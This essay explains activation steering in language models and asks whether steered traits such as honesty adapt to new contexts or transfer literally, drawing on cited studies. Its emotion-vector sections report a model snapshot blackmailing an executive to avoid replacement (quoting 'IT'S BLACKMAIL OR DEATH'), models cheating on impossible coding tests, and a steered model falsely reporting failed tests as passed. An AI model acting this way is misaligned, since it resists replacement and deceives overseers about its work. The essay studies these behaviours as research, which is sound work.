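# Whether steered dispositions in language models adapt to new contexts or transfer literally

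## Steering vectors, dispositions, and what would count as adapting

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it writes, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher picks a trait, finds a direction in the model's internal state that goes with it, and pushes the state along that direction. Suppose the trait is honesty, and the model is a code reviewer that has missed a security hole and been instructed to deflect blame. When the client asks how the review went, the steered model admits the miss. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) builds its honesty tests from cases of this kind.

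In an invented example, the same sort of model is helping to organise a surprise birthday party, and the guest of honour writes to ask what time dinner starts. One honesty-steered model answers "half past seven". Another gives the time and adds that forty friends will be hiding in the back room. Both would have admitted the bug to the client, but the second has carried over a habit of disclosure that was right in the code review but is wrong here. Which of the two models steering tends to produce depends on what the steering vector does inside the network.

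### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers and updates that list through a series of steps called layers. The list for a token at a given layer is called an activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied four fairly small models, which have 28 or 32 layers and 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in each activation. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a vector is an arrow in that space. Adding the vector to the activation moves the point.

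Each layer reads the list it receives, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the list. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream, which is the token's starting list plus the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into probabilities for the next token. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a network do this.

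Adding a steering vector at a single layer can change a whole answer because the input to every later layer is a sum that includes that vector. The effect is hard to predict because a later layer's output depends on everything in the sum, so the same vector can have a large effect in one sentence and almost none in another.

### Computing a steering vector

The early version of the method was very simple. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracted the activation of one from that of the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged such differences over many pairs, so that the quirks of any one pair mattered less. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give a current recipe for free-form text:

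1. Take a set of user prompts. Put two different system prompts (standing instructions to the model) in front of each, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite.
2. Let the model write a response under each instruction. Hundia and colleagues collected 128 training pairs per behaviour.
3. Remove the system prompts, run each prompt and response through the model again, and record the activations at some layer. Average them over the tokens of the response, which leaves one list of numbers per response.
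4. Average those lists over all the responses that show the trait, do the same for the opposite responses, and subtract.

With h⁺ for the activations of responses that show the trait and h⁻ for the others, the steering vector is

$$v = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

and during generation the researcher replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the trait. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the same two equations for sets of prompts that differ in size, so the examples need not come in matched pairs. There are variants of step 3 as well, such as using only the last token of the response, or the last token before the response begins.

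Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two honest responses have average activations of (5, 1) and (3, 3), so their mean is (4, 2). Two dishonest ones have averages of (1, 2) and (1, 4), so their mean is (1, 3). The steering vector is v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). If α is 2, steering adds (6, −2) to every activation. A new token at (2, 5) moves to (8, 3), and a token from a different conversation, at (−4, 0), moves to (2, −2). The plain formula makes the same change regardless of the conversation. In conditional steering, the input can determine whether the vector is added, how strongly, or in which direction.

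The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of responses have in common, such as the topic. It keeps everything that differs systematically between them, whether or not the researcher had that difference in mind. In the honesty data of Herbster and colleagues, all 50 training scenarios have a model answering for its own failure, and leaving out a relevant fact counts as dishonest. Telling the truth and volunteering information therefore go together throughout. No arithmetic on those examples can say which of the two the vector stands for, so a model that spoils surprise parties would be a foreseeable product of the recipe. (Their method fits a classifier where the recipe above subtracts means, but for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B the two directions were close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.)

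The equations also don't specify which layer to steer or how strongly, so researchers mostly choose both by trial. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths each on multiple-choice questions, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. They then shortened the search by steering only at the three layers where the two sets of training activations separate most cleanly along the vector. This recovered a median of 97% of the best available improvement on multiple-choice questions, and 90–100% in free-form text, depending on which tokens were used to compute the vector.

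Strong steering can also damage the text, so the search has to limit that damage. Herbster and colleagues had a judge model score honesty and coherence separately, then looked for the setting that scored highest on honesty while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered, well-instructed model. For the plain formula on the 80-layer Llama model, this selected layer 26 and a strength of α = 4. (Strengths can't be compared across papers, because each scales its vectors differently.) Raj instead capped the loss on three general benchmarks. Under a cap of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen nonzero settings kept both their behavioural gain and their benchmark scores on fresh data, compared with 72.7% under a cap of three points.

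When a paper reports that a vector works, the result is for a vector, layer and strength chosen because they did well on a particular kind of case. Fresh examples of the same kind are a fair check on that choice, but they are weak evidence of how the vector will behave in other kinds of context. Raj found that results on selection data agreed strongly with results on held-out data in the same format, but that transfer to free-form answers was uneven.

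### Dispositions as if-then patterns

A disposition is a tendency to act in certain ways under certain conditions. Dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if placed in water. Honesty also depends on conditions. For example, an honest person tells the truth when someone relies on their answer, but doesn't have to announce every fact they know.

Psychologists took a long time to find good evidence for this picture of human traits. People's behaviour turned out to correlate only weakly across situations. The older view held that a trait sets how much of a behaviour a person shows overall, and treated variation between situations as noise to average away. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that much of this variation is part of the personality itself. Their main evidence came from a summer camp, where observers followed children aged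 7 to 13 for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when a peer teased them or made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

The researchers scored each child against the camp's average for that situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Child 28's aggression peaked when a peer was friendly and was about average after a warning. On average, such profiles recurred in a second, separate sample of the same situations. The mean correlation between the two samples was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. These correlations are moderate, and some children had much steadier profiles than others (0.89 for Child 9 against 0.49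 for Child 28), but they are clearly above the zero expected if the profiles were noise.

On the if-then account, a trait can produce different behaviour in different contexts, and a constant level of some behaviour can be a sign that the trait is missing. Measuring honesty by counting disclosures and averaging over contexts would give the party-spoiling model the higher score.

None of this establishes that language models have if-then profiles of their own. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for such profiles in two models with about eight billion parameters. They sorted personality questions into 30 topics and, for each topic, identified the neurons (single units within a layer) whose activity differed between prompts for a trait and prompts for its opposite. In a two-dimensional projection, the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart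 as different traits were. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence against treating a model's personality as one fixed thing. The result is suggestive, but the comparison used each neuron's raw rate of activity. A neuron that responds to cooking will be more active on cooking questions whatever the personality, so some of the distance between topics may reflect subject matter rather than personality.

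### Four possible outcomes in a new context

Take an honesty vector computed from confessions about coding mistakes, and try it on two new requests. In one, a tenant asks a letting agency's assistant whether a flat has had damp. It has, and the agency has told the assistant to play it down. The other is the birthday guest's question about dinner. Steering can turn out in four ways, with invented examples here:

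| Outcome | Tenant asks about damp | Guest of honour asks when dinner starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting transfer | Says that the back bedroom had damp last winter | Gives the time |
| Literal transfer | Confesses to an oversight, then mentions the damp | Gives the time and confesses to the surprise party |
| Incoherence | Repeats "the honest truth is" until the answer breaks off | Does the same |
| No effect | Praises the flat's condition | Gives the time |

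Fitting transfer means that steering changes behaviour where the trait is relevant, in a form suited to the new context, and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Literal transfer means that steering reproduces the wording or act the vector was derived from, whether or not it suits the context. Steering is incoherent if the text stops being fluent, consistent or on topic. It has no effect if the model behaves as it would have done unsteered.

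All three failures have appeared in experiments. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides a clear example of literal transfer. It kept the task fixed and changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse with them. This is what one would expect if the vector promotes a particular output rather than the task behind it. The vectors were much larger than the models' natural activation changes, so smaller ones might behave differently.

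Incoherence mostly comes from steering too strongly or at the wrong layer. When Herbster and colleagues steered toward compassion with the plain formula, high strengths severely reduced coherence at layers beyond 30. Steering can also fail in ways that an average over inputs hides. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier findings that a vector that works well on average can have almost no effect on some inputs and move behaviour the wrong way on others.

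### Two kinds of test case

A tester who used only the tenant's question from the table could not tell fitting transfer from literal transfer, because the tenant learns about the damp either way. With only the guest's question, the tester could not tell fitting transfer from no effect. To judge an outcome as fitting, a tester needs to run the same vector at the same strength on cases that call for the trait and cases that do not.

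In a hypothetical example, an unsteered model discloses the relevant fact in 30 of 100 cases where it should, and discloses something in 5 of 100 cases where it should not. Vector A raises appropriate disclosures to 90 and leaves inappropriate ones at 5. Vector B also raises appropriate disclosures to 90, but raises inappropriate ones to 80. A test limited to the tenant and client cases, where the model should disclose, would rate the vectors equal. Vector B has mostly made disclosure more likely in all cases, which signal detection theory describes as a change of criterion without much gain in discrimination.

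Many evaluations of steering check whether the target behaviour changes but not whether closely related behaviour stays the same. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) separate these two questions. For example, if a model is steered to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, a tester must also check that it still refuses dangerous ones. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they tabulated, only one had fully checked related behaviour of this sort, and one more had done so in part. They also point out that AxBench, a large steering benchmark, requires the steered concept to appear in the output even when it is irrelevant to the question. A high AxBench score is therefore compatible with literal transfer, and the benchmark may even reward it.

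Even with both kinds of case, the tester still has to decide what the right behaviour is, which can be hard. Suppose the birthday guest asks outright whether there will be a party. An honest model wouldn't lie, but that doesn't mean it has to tell the guest. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that wanted a particular task for a confidential reason. The agents could make a false or misleading claim, reveal the reason, or refuse to explain. Refusing to explain is compatible with honesty, so a scoring rule that counts only disclosure as honest would penalise a model for being discreet. The tester has to set the standard before looking at the outputs, because almost any output can be counted as "fitting" if the term is vague enough.

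### Three views of what steering does

The general-trait view is that a vector shifts a broad trait, which the rest of the model expresses in whatever form the situation calls for. Its best-known support is the work on persona vectors (steering vectors for character traits) in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). The same-push view is that the vector adds the same push in every context, so it makes the wording or acts it was derived from more likely whether or not they fit. The persona view is that a model represents a trait differently under each character it plays, so a vector's effect depends on the character. For example, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), one vector from the default assistant appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

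## The view that steering shifts a general trait

The general-trait view starts from the idea that a language model has to learn how different kinds of people behave in order to predict the next word of a story, an argument or a complaint. Anthropic notes in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and that a character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in the first phase of training, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Talking to an AI assistant is then roughly like talking to a character in a story.

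If a model already represents what honest people do in thousands of situations, an honesty vector only has to set how honest the current character is. The later layers can then compute what honesty implies in a given context. Fifty confessions about coding mistakes might therefore be enough to make the model candid with a tenant about damp in a flat, even though none of them mentions housing.

### How a constant vector can have varying effects

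For steering to shift a general trait, one fixed vector must have different effects in different conversations. This would be impossible if every later layer were linear, because adding the same vector to the input of a linear system always changes the output by the same amount. Steering would then raise the score of the word "sorry" by as much in a recipe as in an apology.

Real layers are nonlinear, and many of their units do almost nothing until their input passes a threshold. Suppose that one unit in a later layer promotes disclosure, and that its output is

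$$\max(0,\ t + r - 3)$$

where t is the level of the honesty trait and r is how much someone relies on the answer. Unsteered, t is 1. The tenant who asks about damp relies on the answer (r = 2) and the birthday guest who asks when dinner starts does not (r = 0), so the unit is silent in both cases. Steering that adds 2 to t raises the output to 2 for the tenant and leaves it at 0 for the guest, which is fitting transfer. Steering that adds 4 gives 4 for the tenant, but also 2 for the guest, and the surprise is out. The numbers are invented. They show that a constant vector can in principle respect context, and that the same vector can stop doing so at a higher strength.

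*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced where refusal vectors act inside three small models. The most important connections ran to the MLPs (blocks that process each token separately), the attention values (the content that tokens pass on to later tokens) and the final step that scores possible next words. The direct effect through the attention values was the same whatever the input. This is expected because attention takes a weighted average over tokens, and adding the same amount to every token shifts the average by that amount. The nonlinear MLPs are therefore a natural place to look for any adjustment to context.

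There is also a duller reason why effects vary. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a constant shift in log-odds. If p is the probability that the unsteered model gives to a concept or persona, p′ the probability after steering, m the steering strength and a a constant, then

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + a\,m$$

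A shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. This raises the probability of a behaviour from 50% to 95% or from 5% to 51%, but from 0.1% to only 2%. In the experiments, persona-matching behaviour rose along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased, as the formula predicts.

A vector that shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by the same amount in every context can look selective when a researcher counts how often the behaviour occurs. Effects that vary across contexts are therefore weak evidence for the general-trait view. Stronger evidence would be steering that produces behaviour absent from the examples used to build the vector.

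### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona-vector study automated the extraction of trait vectors. A researcher supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description, and the pipeline writes the contrasting prompts and computes the vector. The study focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. It used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

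Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. When a system prompt encouraged a trait, the activations moved along that trait's vector before the response began, and the distance they moved predicted how the model would behave.

Some of the best evidence that persona vectors represent something broad comes from fine-tuning. When Anthropic fine-tuned models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to maths problems, the models became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the persona vectors during generation reversed these changes, even though the vectors were computed from prompted role-play and the changes came from training.

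However, subtracting the vector lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A vector that set only the trait should not make a model worse at exam questions. Anthropic got better results by adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Fitting the data then required less change to the model's own personality, and its MMLU scores barely fell.

These traits are a poor test of whether a model adapts a steered disposition to context, because almost no request calls for evil or for made-up facts. If a model is evil in every context, the trait has transferred broadly, but we can't tell whether the model is judging where the trait fits.

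### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The emotion study is a better test, since emotions lead people to do different things in different circumstances. Anthropic listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters feel each one. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and used its activations to extract a vector for each emotion.

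One test checked whether the vectors track more than emotional vocabulary. In it, a user says they took Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the size of the dose changes. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activity along the "afraid" vector increased and activity along the "calm" vector decreased.

The blackmail test put the model in the role of Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, Alex learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. Steering away from "calm" produced extreme responses, including the line "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

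Steering toward anger increased blackmail at moderate strength, but at high strength the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost a reason to hesitate.

In the second test, the model faced coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The test cases shared a mathematical property, so the model could pass them with a shortcut that would not work in general. "Desperate" activity rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed. Steering showed that the link was causal. Increasing "desperate" activity made the model cheat more, with rates ranging from about 5% to about 70%, while increasing "calm" activity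 made it cheat less.

Steering away from "calm" and steering toward "desperate" increased cheating by similar amounts, but affected the text differently. The model wrote outbursts in capitals and celebrated when the tests passed if it was steered away from "calm". Steering toward "desperate" sometimes led it to cheat in calm, methodical prose with no sign of emotion. These unemotional cases are strong evidence against the idea that an emotion vector only makes emotional words more likely, since the behaviour changed even when those words were missing.

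Two later studies with open models found effects in the same direction. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small case study, built a desperate-versus-calm steering direction from 20 pairs of sentences and tested it on Gemma 3 12B. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used the story method on three models and studied desperation in Qwen3.6-27B using coding tasks with contradictory tests.

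| Study and behaviour | Away from desperation | Unsteered | Toward desperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*: blackmail | 13% | 67% | 80% |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues: cheating, first task | 64% | 97% | not given |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues: cheating, second task | not given | 41% | 83% |

The Gemma rates are rough because they rest on one scenario with 15 to 20 runs per condition. At twice the strength shown in the table, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of outputs coherent. As a control, the study also steered with four random directions of the same size, and none of those outputs were coherent.

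Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also built a vector they call task badness. They had the models write stories about everyday jobs going well or badly, such as getting a soufflé to rise or tuning an old piano. None of the stories contained cheating. Subtracting this vector from Qwen cut cheating on the first task from 97% to 39%. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. A random vector made no difference. The result is easier to explain if the vector represents a general state of things going badly than if it represents the wording of stories about soufflés and pianos.

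However, steering Gemma-4-31B on either task badness or desperation did not change its cheating on a business task whose instructions didn't make clear whether opening a competitor's file was allowed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state drives only cheating that the model recognises as cheating. If so, the vector's effect depends on how the model understands the situation, much as the general-trait view predicts. But most of the models that opened the file did so after at most one rejection, so steering may have had no effect simply because little pressure had built up.

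### Emotions or situations

A desperate character in a story usually has few options left, so a vector computed from such stories may represent the emotion, the predicament, or both. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the predicament rather than the emotion may drive behaviour, with the emotion vector as an imperfect proxy for the predicament.

Peiris's main evidence is Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering that model toward positive emotions increased destructive actions during agentic tasks, and steering it toward negative ones reduced them. A vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia". Anthropic suggested that negative emotions push the model to stop and think. Peiris thinks a simpler explanation is that both vectors make the model act as if it were in a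 situation that calls for care. The same hypothesis would explain why the model cheated in a calm tone when steered toward "desperate", because it would be acting like an agent with no good options.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, who did not set out to settle this question, split task badness into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder, then steered with each at equal strength. The emotional part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, while the remainder cut it only to 70%. This somewhat favours emotions, but it isn't decisive because the emotion vectors also came from stories and could carry information about predicaments.

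The two readings mostly agree about transfer. On both, the vector sets something general and the rest of the model determines the behaviour. They differ in unusual cases, such as a calm person with no options left. On Peiris's account, steering toward calm in such a case could change the tone without changing the cheating.

### Traits and knowledge

If a vector only sets a trait and the model supplies the details, steering should work well for traits and badly for targets that are mostly details. Bas and Novak (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They computed vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, each from 200 examples, and compared steering with telling the same model to play the part. A judge model scored how strongly each response showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

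| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions and can't inject knowledge. This may be because they computed the vectors by averaging over 200 examples, which keeps what Curie's answers have in common, perhaps a certain seriousness, and loses what is particular to each, such as the date of a discovery. A prompt that names Curie leads the model to retrieve facts it learned in training, which the vector may not do.

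Other results from the same study fit the general-trait view less well. Steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, while the two prompted baselines averaged 78.6 and 82.4. For coherence, steered responses averaged 49.3 and the baselines about 88. Bas and Novak report that steered models often dropped the user's question and produced only the steered behaviour. A model that had adapted extraversion to a question about tax would still answer the question. Both scores fell steadily as steering strength increased, and the averages cover all trials, so weaker steering would probably score higher. Still, a trait score of 90.8 does not show that the trait was expressed in a way that suited the request.

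### Persona vectors as gates

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, propose a more definite mechanism, in which a model's weights hold many routes from a situation to a response, some of which contradict each other. In their account, persona vectors are "gateway features", and the model's position along one of them determines which routes are open. Steering a model toward evil would open routes it had already learned in training, rather than teach it how an evil person answers questions about medicine or politics.

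The first argument for this view comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave much more widely. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder. When they later asked the model whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. Training on file deletion can't have taught the model about dinner guests, so it must already have been capable of this behaviour. The comparison with steering is close because simple forms of fine-tuning can amount to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, as steering does.

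The second argument draws on studies, cited by Beckmann and Butlin, in which steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This is what we would expect if the vector selects which computation the model performs, because it would have to be added before that computation begins.

The first argument is good evidence that broad patterns of behaviour exist in the weights and that a small change can bring them out. The second is weaker, because almost any theory would predict that a vector added near the end does little, with so few layers left to act through. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning and found that steering at different layers gave similar performance. The study does offer the gate proposal some support of another kind. The change that an early vector caused in later layers was nearly at right angles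 to the vectors that worked when added directly at those layers, so the network was evidently transforming the early vector and not just carrying it forward.

A sharper test is to add the vector at one layer and subtract it a few layers later. If the vector opens a gate between those layers, its effect should persist after the subtraction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tried this with two models and four word tasks, and found no evidence that the added vector quickly produced a self-sustaining state. Those vectors represented tasks, not traits, so the result is evidence against gates for traits only by analogy. The same test on a persona vector would be much more informative.

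### Human-like behaviour and appropriate behaviour

Even if a steered model does what a person with the trait would do, as this view holds, that may still be the wrong thing to do. For example, cheating on an impossible coding test is a bad way to write software, even though it is a very recognisable response to desperation and so expresses the trait well.

Admirable traits have the same problem. Human writing has many honest characters who blurt things out, because confessions make better scenes than tactful silences. A model that learned about honesty from such writing could spoil a surprise party and still accurately portray one kind of honest person. The general-trait view doesn't rule this out, but experiments on honesty vectors can measure how often it happens.

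Steered behaviour is also not reliably human-like. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered small models with emotions in economic games and compared the changes with those seen in people. When deciding whether to accept an offered split of money, several models shifted in the same direction as people. In a game about escalating a commitment, some of the same models showed no such shift or moved slightly the other way. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that behaviour did not simply rise or fall with the strength of an emotion, which they regard as consistent with psychological theory. The size and even the direction of an effect can therefore depend on the model, the task and the strength of the emotion.

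Turning a trait down can cause a failure with no clear human counterpart. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted task badness at twice the strength that had worked well, Qwen stopped cheating completely. But in 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after reading that the test had failed. A calm programmer would still notice the failure, but the steering had removed the model's ability to recognize failure along with its distress. Qwen still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs, because when it can solve the task, it is correct to believe that the test has passed.

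Defenders of the general-trait view can reply that these researchers steered toward the wrong trait. Models are trained on text about tactful honesty and level-headed persistence as well as bluntness and desperation, so a researcher who wants appropriate behaviour should extract a vector for one of the first two. This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the choice of examples. To get a vector for tactful honesty, researchers would have to include people who keep a harmless secret among the honest examples and people who disclose too much among the contrasting ones.

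## The view that steering adds the same push everywhere

The same-push view starts from the arithmetic of steering. The plain formula adds the same αv whatever the model is reading, so for any two activations h₁ and h₂,

$$(h_1 + \alpha v) - (h_2 + \alpha v) = h_1 - h_2$$

In the earlier example with two numbers, steering moved one token from (2, 5) to (8, 3) and another from (−4, 0) to (2, −2), so they stayed (6, 5) apart. Likewise, at the steered layer, the tenant's question about damp and the guest's question about dinner remain exactly as easy to tell apart, and both have moved the same distance toward disclosure. Only the later layers can make the vector affect one more than the other. On the same-push view, those layers don't do this reliably enough to keep the behaviour out of contexts where it doesn't belong.

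### A push of +3 in log-odds

Suppose that a vector adds 3 to the log-odds of refusing, whatever the request:

| Request | Log-odds before | Chance of refusal before | Log-odds after | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −4 | 1.8% | −1 | 27% |
| Borderline | 0 | 50% | 3 | 95% |
| Dangerous | 4 | 98.2% | 7 | 99.9% |

The order of the requests and the gaps of 4 between them stay the same. In signal detection terms, discrimination is unchanged but the criterion is lower, so the model refuses on less evidence of danger.

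Most of the added refusals are of harmless requests, because these are common and their refusal rate had the most room to rise. If 950 of every 1,000 requests are harmless and 50 are borderline, the steered model refuses about 48 borderline requests, up from 25, and about 255 harmless ones, up from 17. An operator who wanted the borderline requests refused therefore gets about ten extra refusals of harmless requests for each extra borderline refusal.

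The toy case assumes that refusal is a single yes-or-no choice, that the vector represents only refusal, and that the push is equal for every request. In real models, a written answer can refuse in part, a vector usually represents more than the target trait, and the push varies from request to request. For instance, later layers rescale their inputs, so the same vector has less effect when it is added to a larger activation.

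Still, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports a real case that comes close. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, failed to recognise contradictions. When told that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice. It labelled every statement an "entailment" (something that follows), so it was almost perfect on statements that do follow.

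Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average activation on successes and added the resulting vector at a late layer. Accuracy on contradictions rose from zero to 100%, but accuracy on valid inferences fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model called many of them contradictions. The vector had made the label "contradiction" more likely without improving the model's logic. Simply raising that label's score had much the same effect on three other reasoning benchmarks.

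A routine check for side effects using trivia questions would have missed this damage, because "contradiction" isn't a possible answer to them. The damage appeared only on closely related cases that the model used to get right. The experiment's design somewhat favours the same-push view, because a vector added near the end of the network passes through few layers that could adapt it. But steering at early layers had only weak and unspecific effects.

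### What else the examples have in common

The problem came from the examples used to build the vector. The model got contradictions right only when it answered "contradiction", so its successes and failures differed in their labels as well as in any reasoning. Vectors for other traits have similar problems, because the two sets of prompts used to build them often differ in ways such as length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing (*AutoLexSteer*, 2026). A vector may also not match the intended concept, and may work only alongside incidental features of the prompt template (*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024).

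A software engineer's informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows what this can look like in a new context. The engineer wanted a vector for paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements. To get it, the engineer contrasted two prompts across five questions about faults such as rusting paint and a knocking engine. One prompt told the model to be an honest mechanic, and the other told it to be a car salesman who spins flaws as features.

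On cars, the vector worked as intended. Stronger steering took the model from honest answers to partial spin and then to full reframing, before the text began to degrade. In other domains, the vector produced theatrical rhetoric instead of subtle spin. When the model assessed a clearly unqualified job candidate, a paltering vector should have produced a misleading case for hiring, but the answer became unstable.

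A salesman differs from a mechanic in energy and showmanship as well as candour, and the showmanship seems to be what transferred. Subtracting the vector worked better, making the model report facts plainly in several domains, even with a prompt to act as a nasty recruiter. The experiment is only an illustration, with five examples, one small model, a single random vector for comparison, and labels the engineer assigned by eye.

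### Why the same vector fails on some inputs

Steering would be predictable if a vector had the same effect on every input. Braun's thesis on unreliable steering vectors tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour, such as a preference for small immediate rewards. It measured how much steering changed the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the one that doesn't. This difference is the log-odds of one answer against the other, so a uniform push would raise it by the same amount on every question.

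The average change was positive, but steering moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way, depending on the format of the training prompts. Across individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. On the six datasets that steered best, the average push was between 2.1 and 3.2, so the toy case's +3 is realistic for a vector that works well. Even on those datasets, roughly 10% to 22% of questions moved the wrong way.

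These numbers fit neither view well. The same-push view is right about the activations, but the effect on the answer varies widely. The general-trait view allows effects to vary only in ways that suit the context, and it does not explain why steering toward a behaviour so often makes that behaviour less likely. Some of the failures may be specific to multiple-choice tests. According to Braun, the 2024 study traced part of the problem to models favouring particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data are balanced.

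Braun considers four explanations:

- Steering may push activations outside the range that later layers met in training, or along a direction that unrelated features share.
- Adding a constant may be too simple to turn one behaviour into its opposite.
- The strength needed may differ from one input to another.
- The direction that stands for a behaviour may change with the topic, style or task.

To choose between them, Braun looked at the geometry of the training examples. One useful property is directional agreement, or how closely the difference within each pair of examples lines up with the final vector. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean, (3, 0), points nearly the same way as both. If the differences are instead (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the mean is (0.5, 1), a short vector at right angles to the second difference. Steering along it does not move an input like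 the second pair from one behaviour to the other.

A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones, because more of each difference cancelled out in the averaging.

The other property is how well the two sets of activations separate along the vector. Braun measures it with the d′ statistic,

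$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions along the vector of the examples with and without the behaviour. If the two means are at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives a d′ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1, with heavy overlap. (This d′ describes the training examples. It doesn't measure whether the steered model judges cases well, and adding a constant to every activation leaves it unchanged.)

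Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. The lengths of the differences varied by a similar proportion in good and bad datasets, which counts against the third explanation. Braun favours the second, that a single constant direction is too simple for many behaviours, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and comes from one older model. Both properties are easy to compute before any steering, so they are useful as a warning. But they predict success on questions like the training ones, and a model steered with a vector that passes both checks could still spoil the surprise party.

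### Many vectors with similar effects

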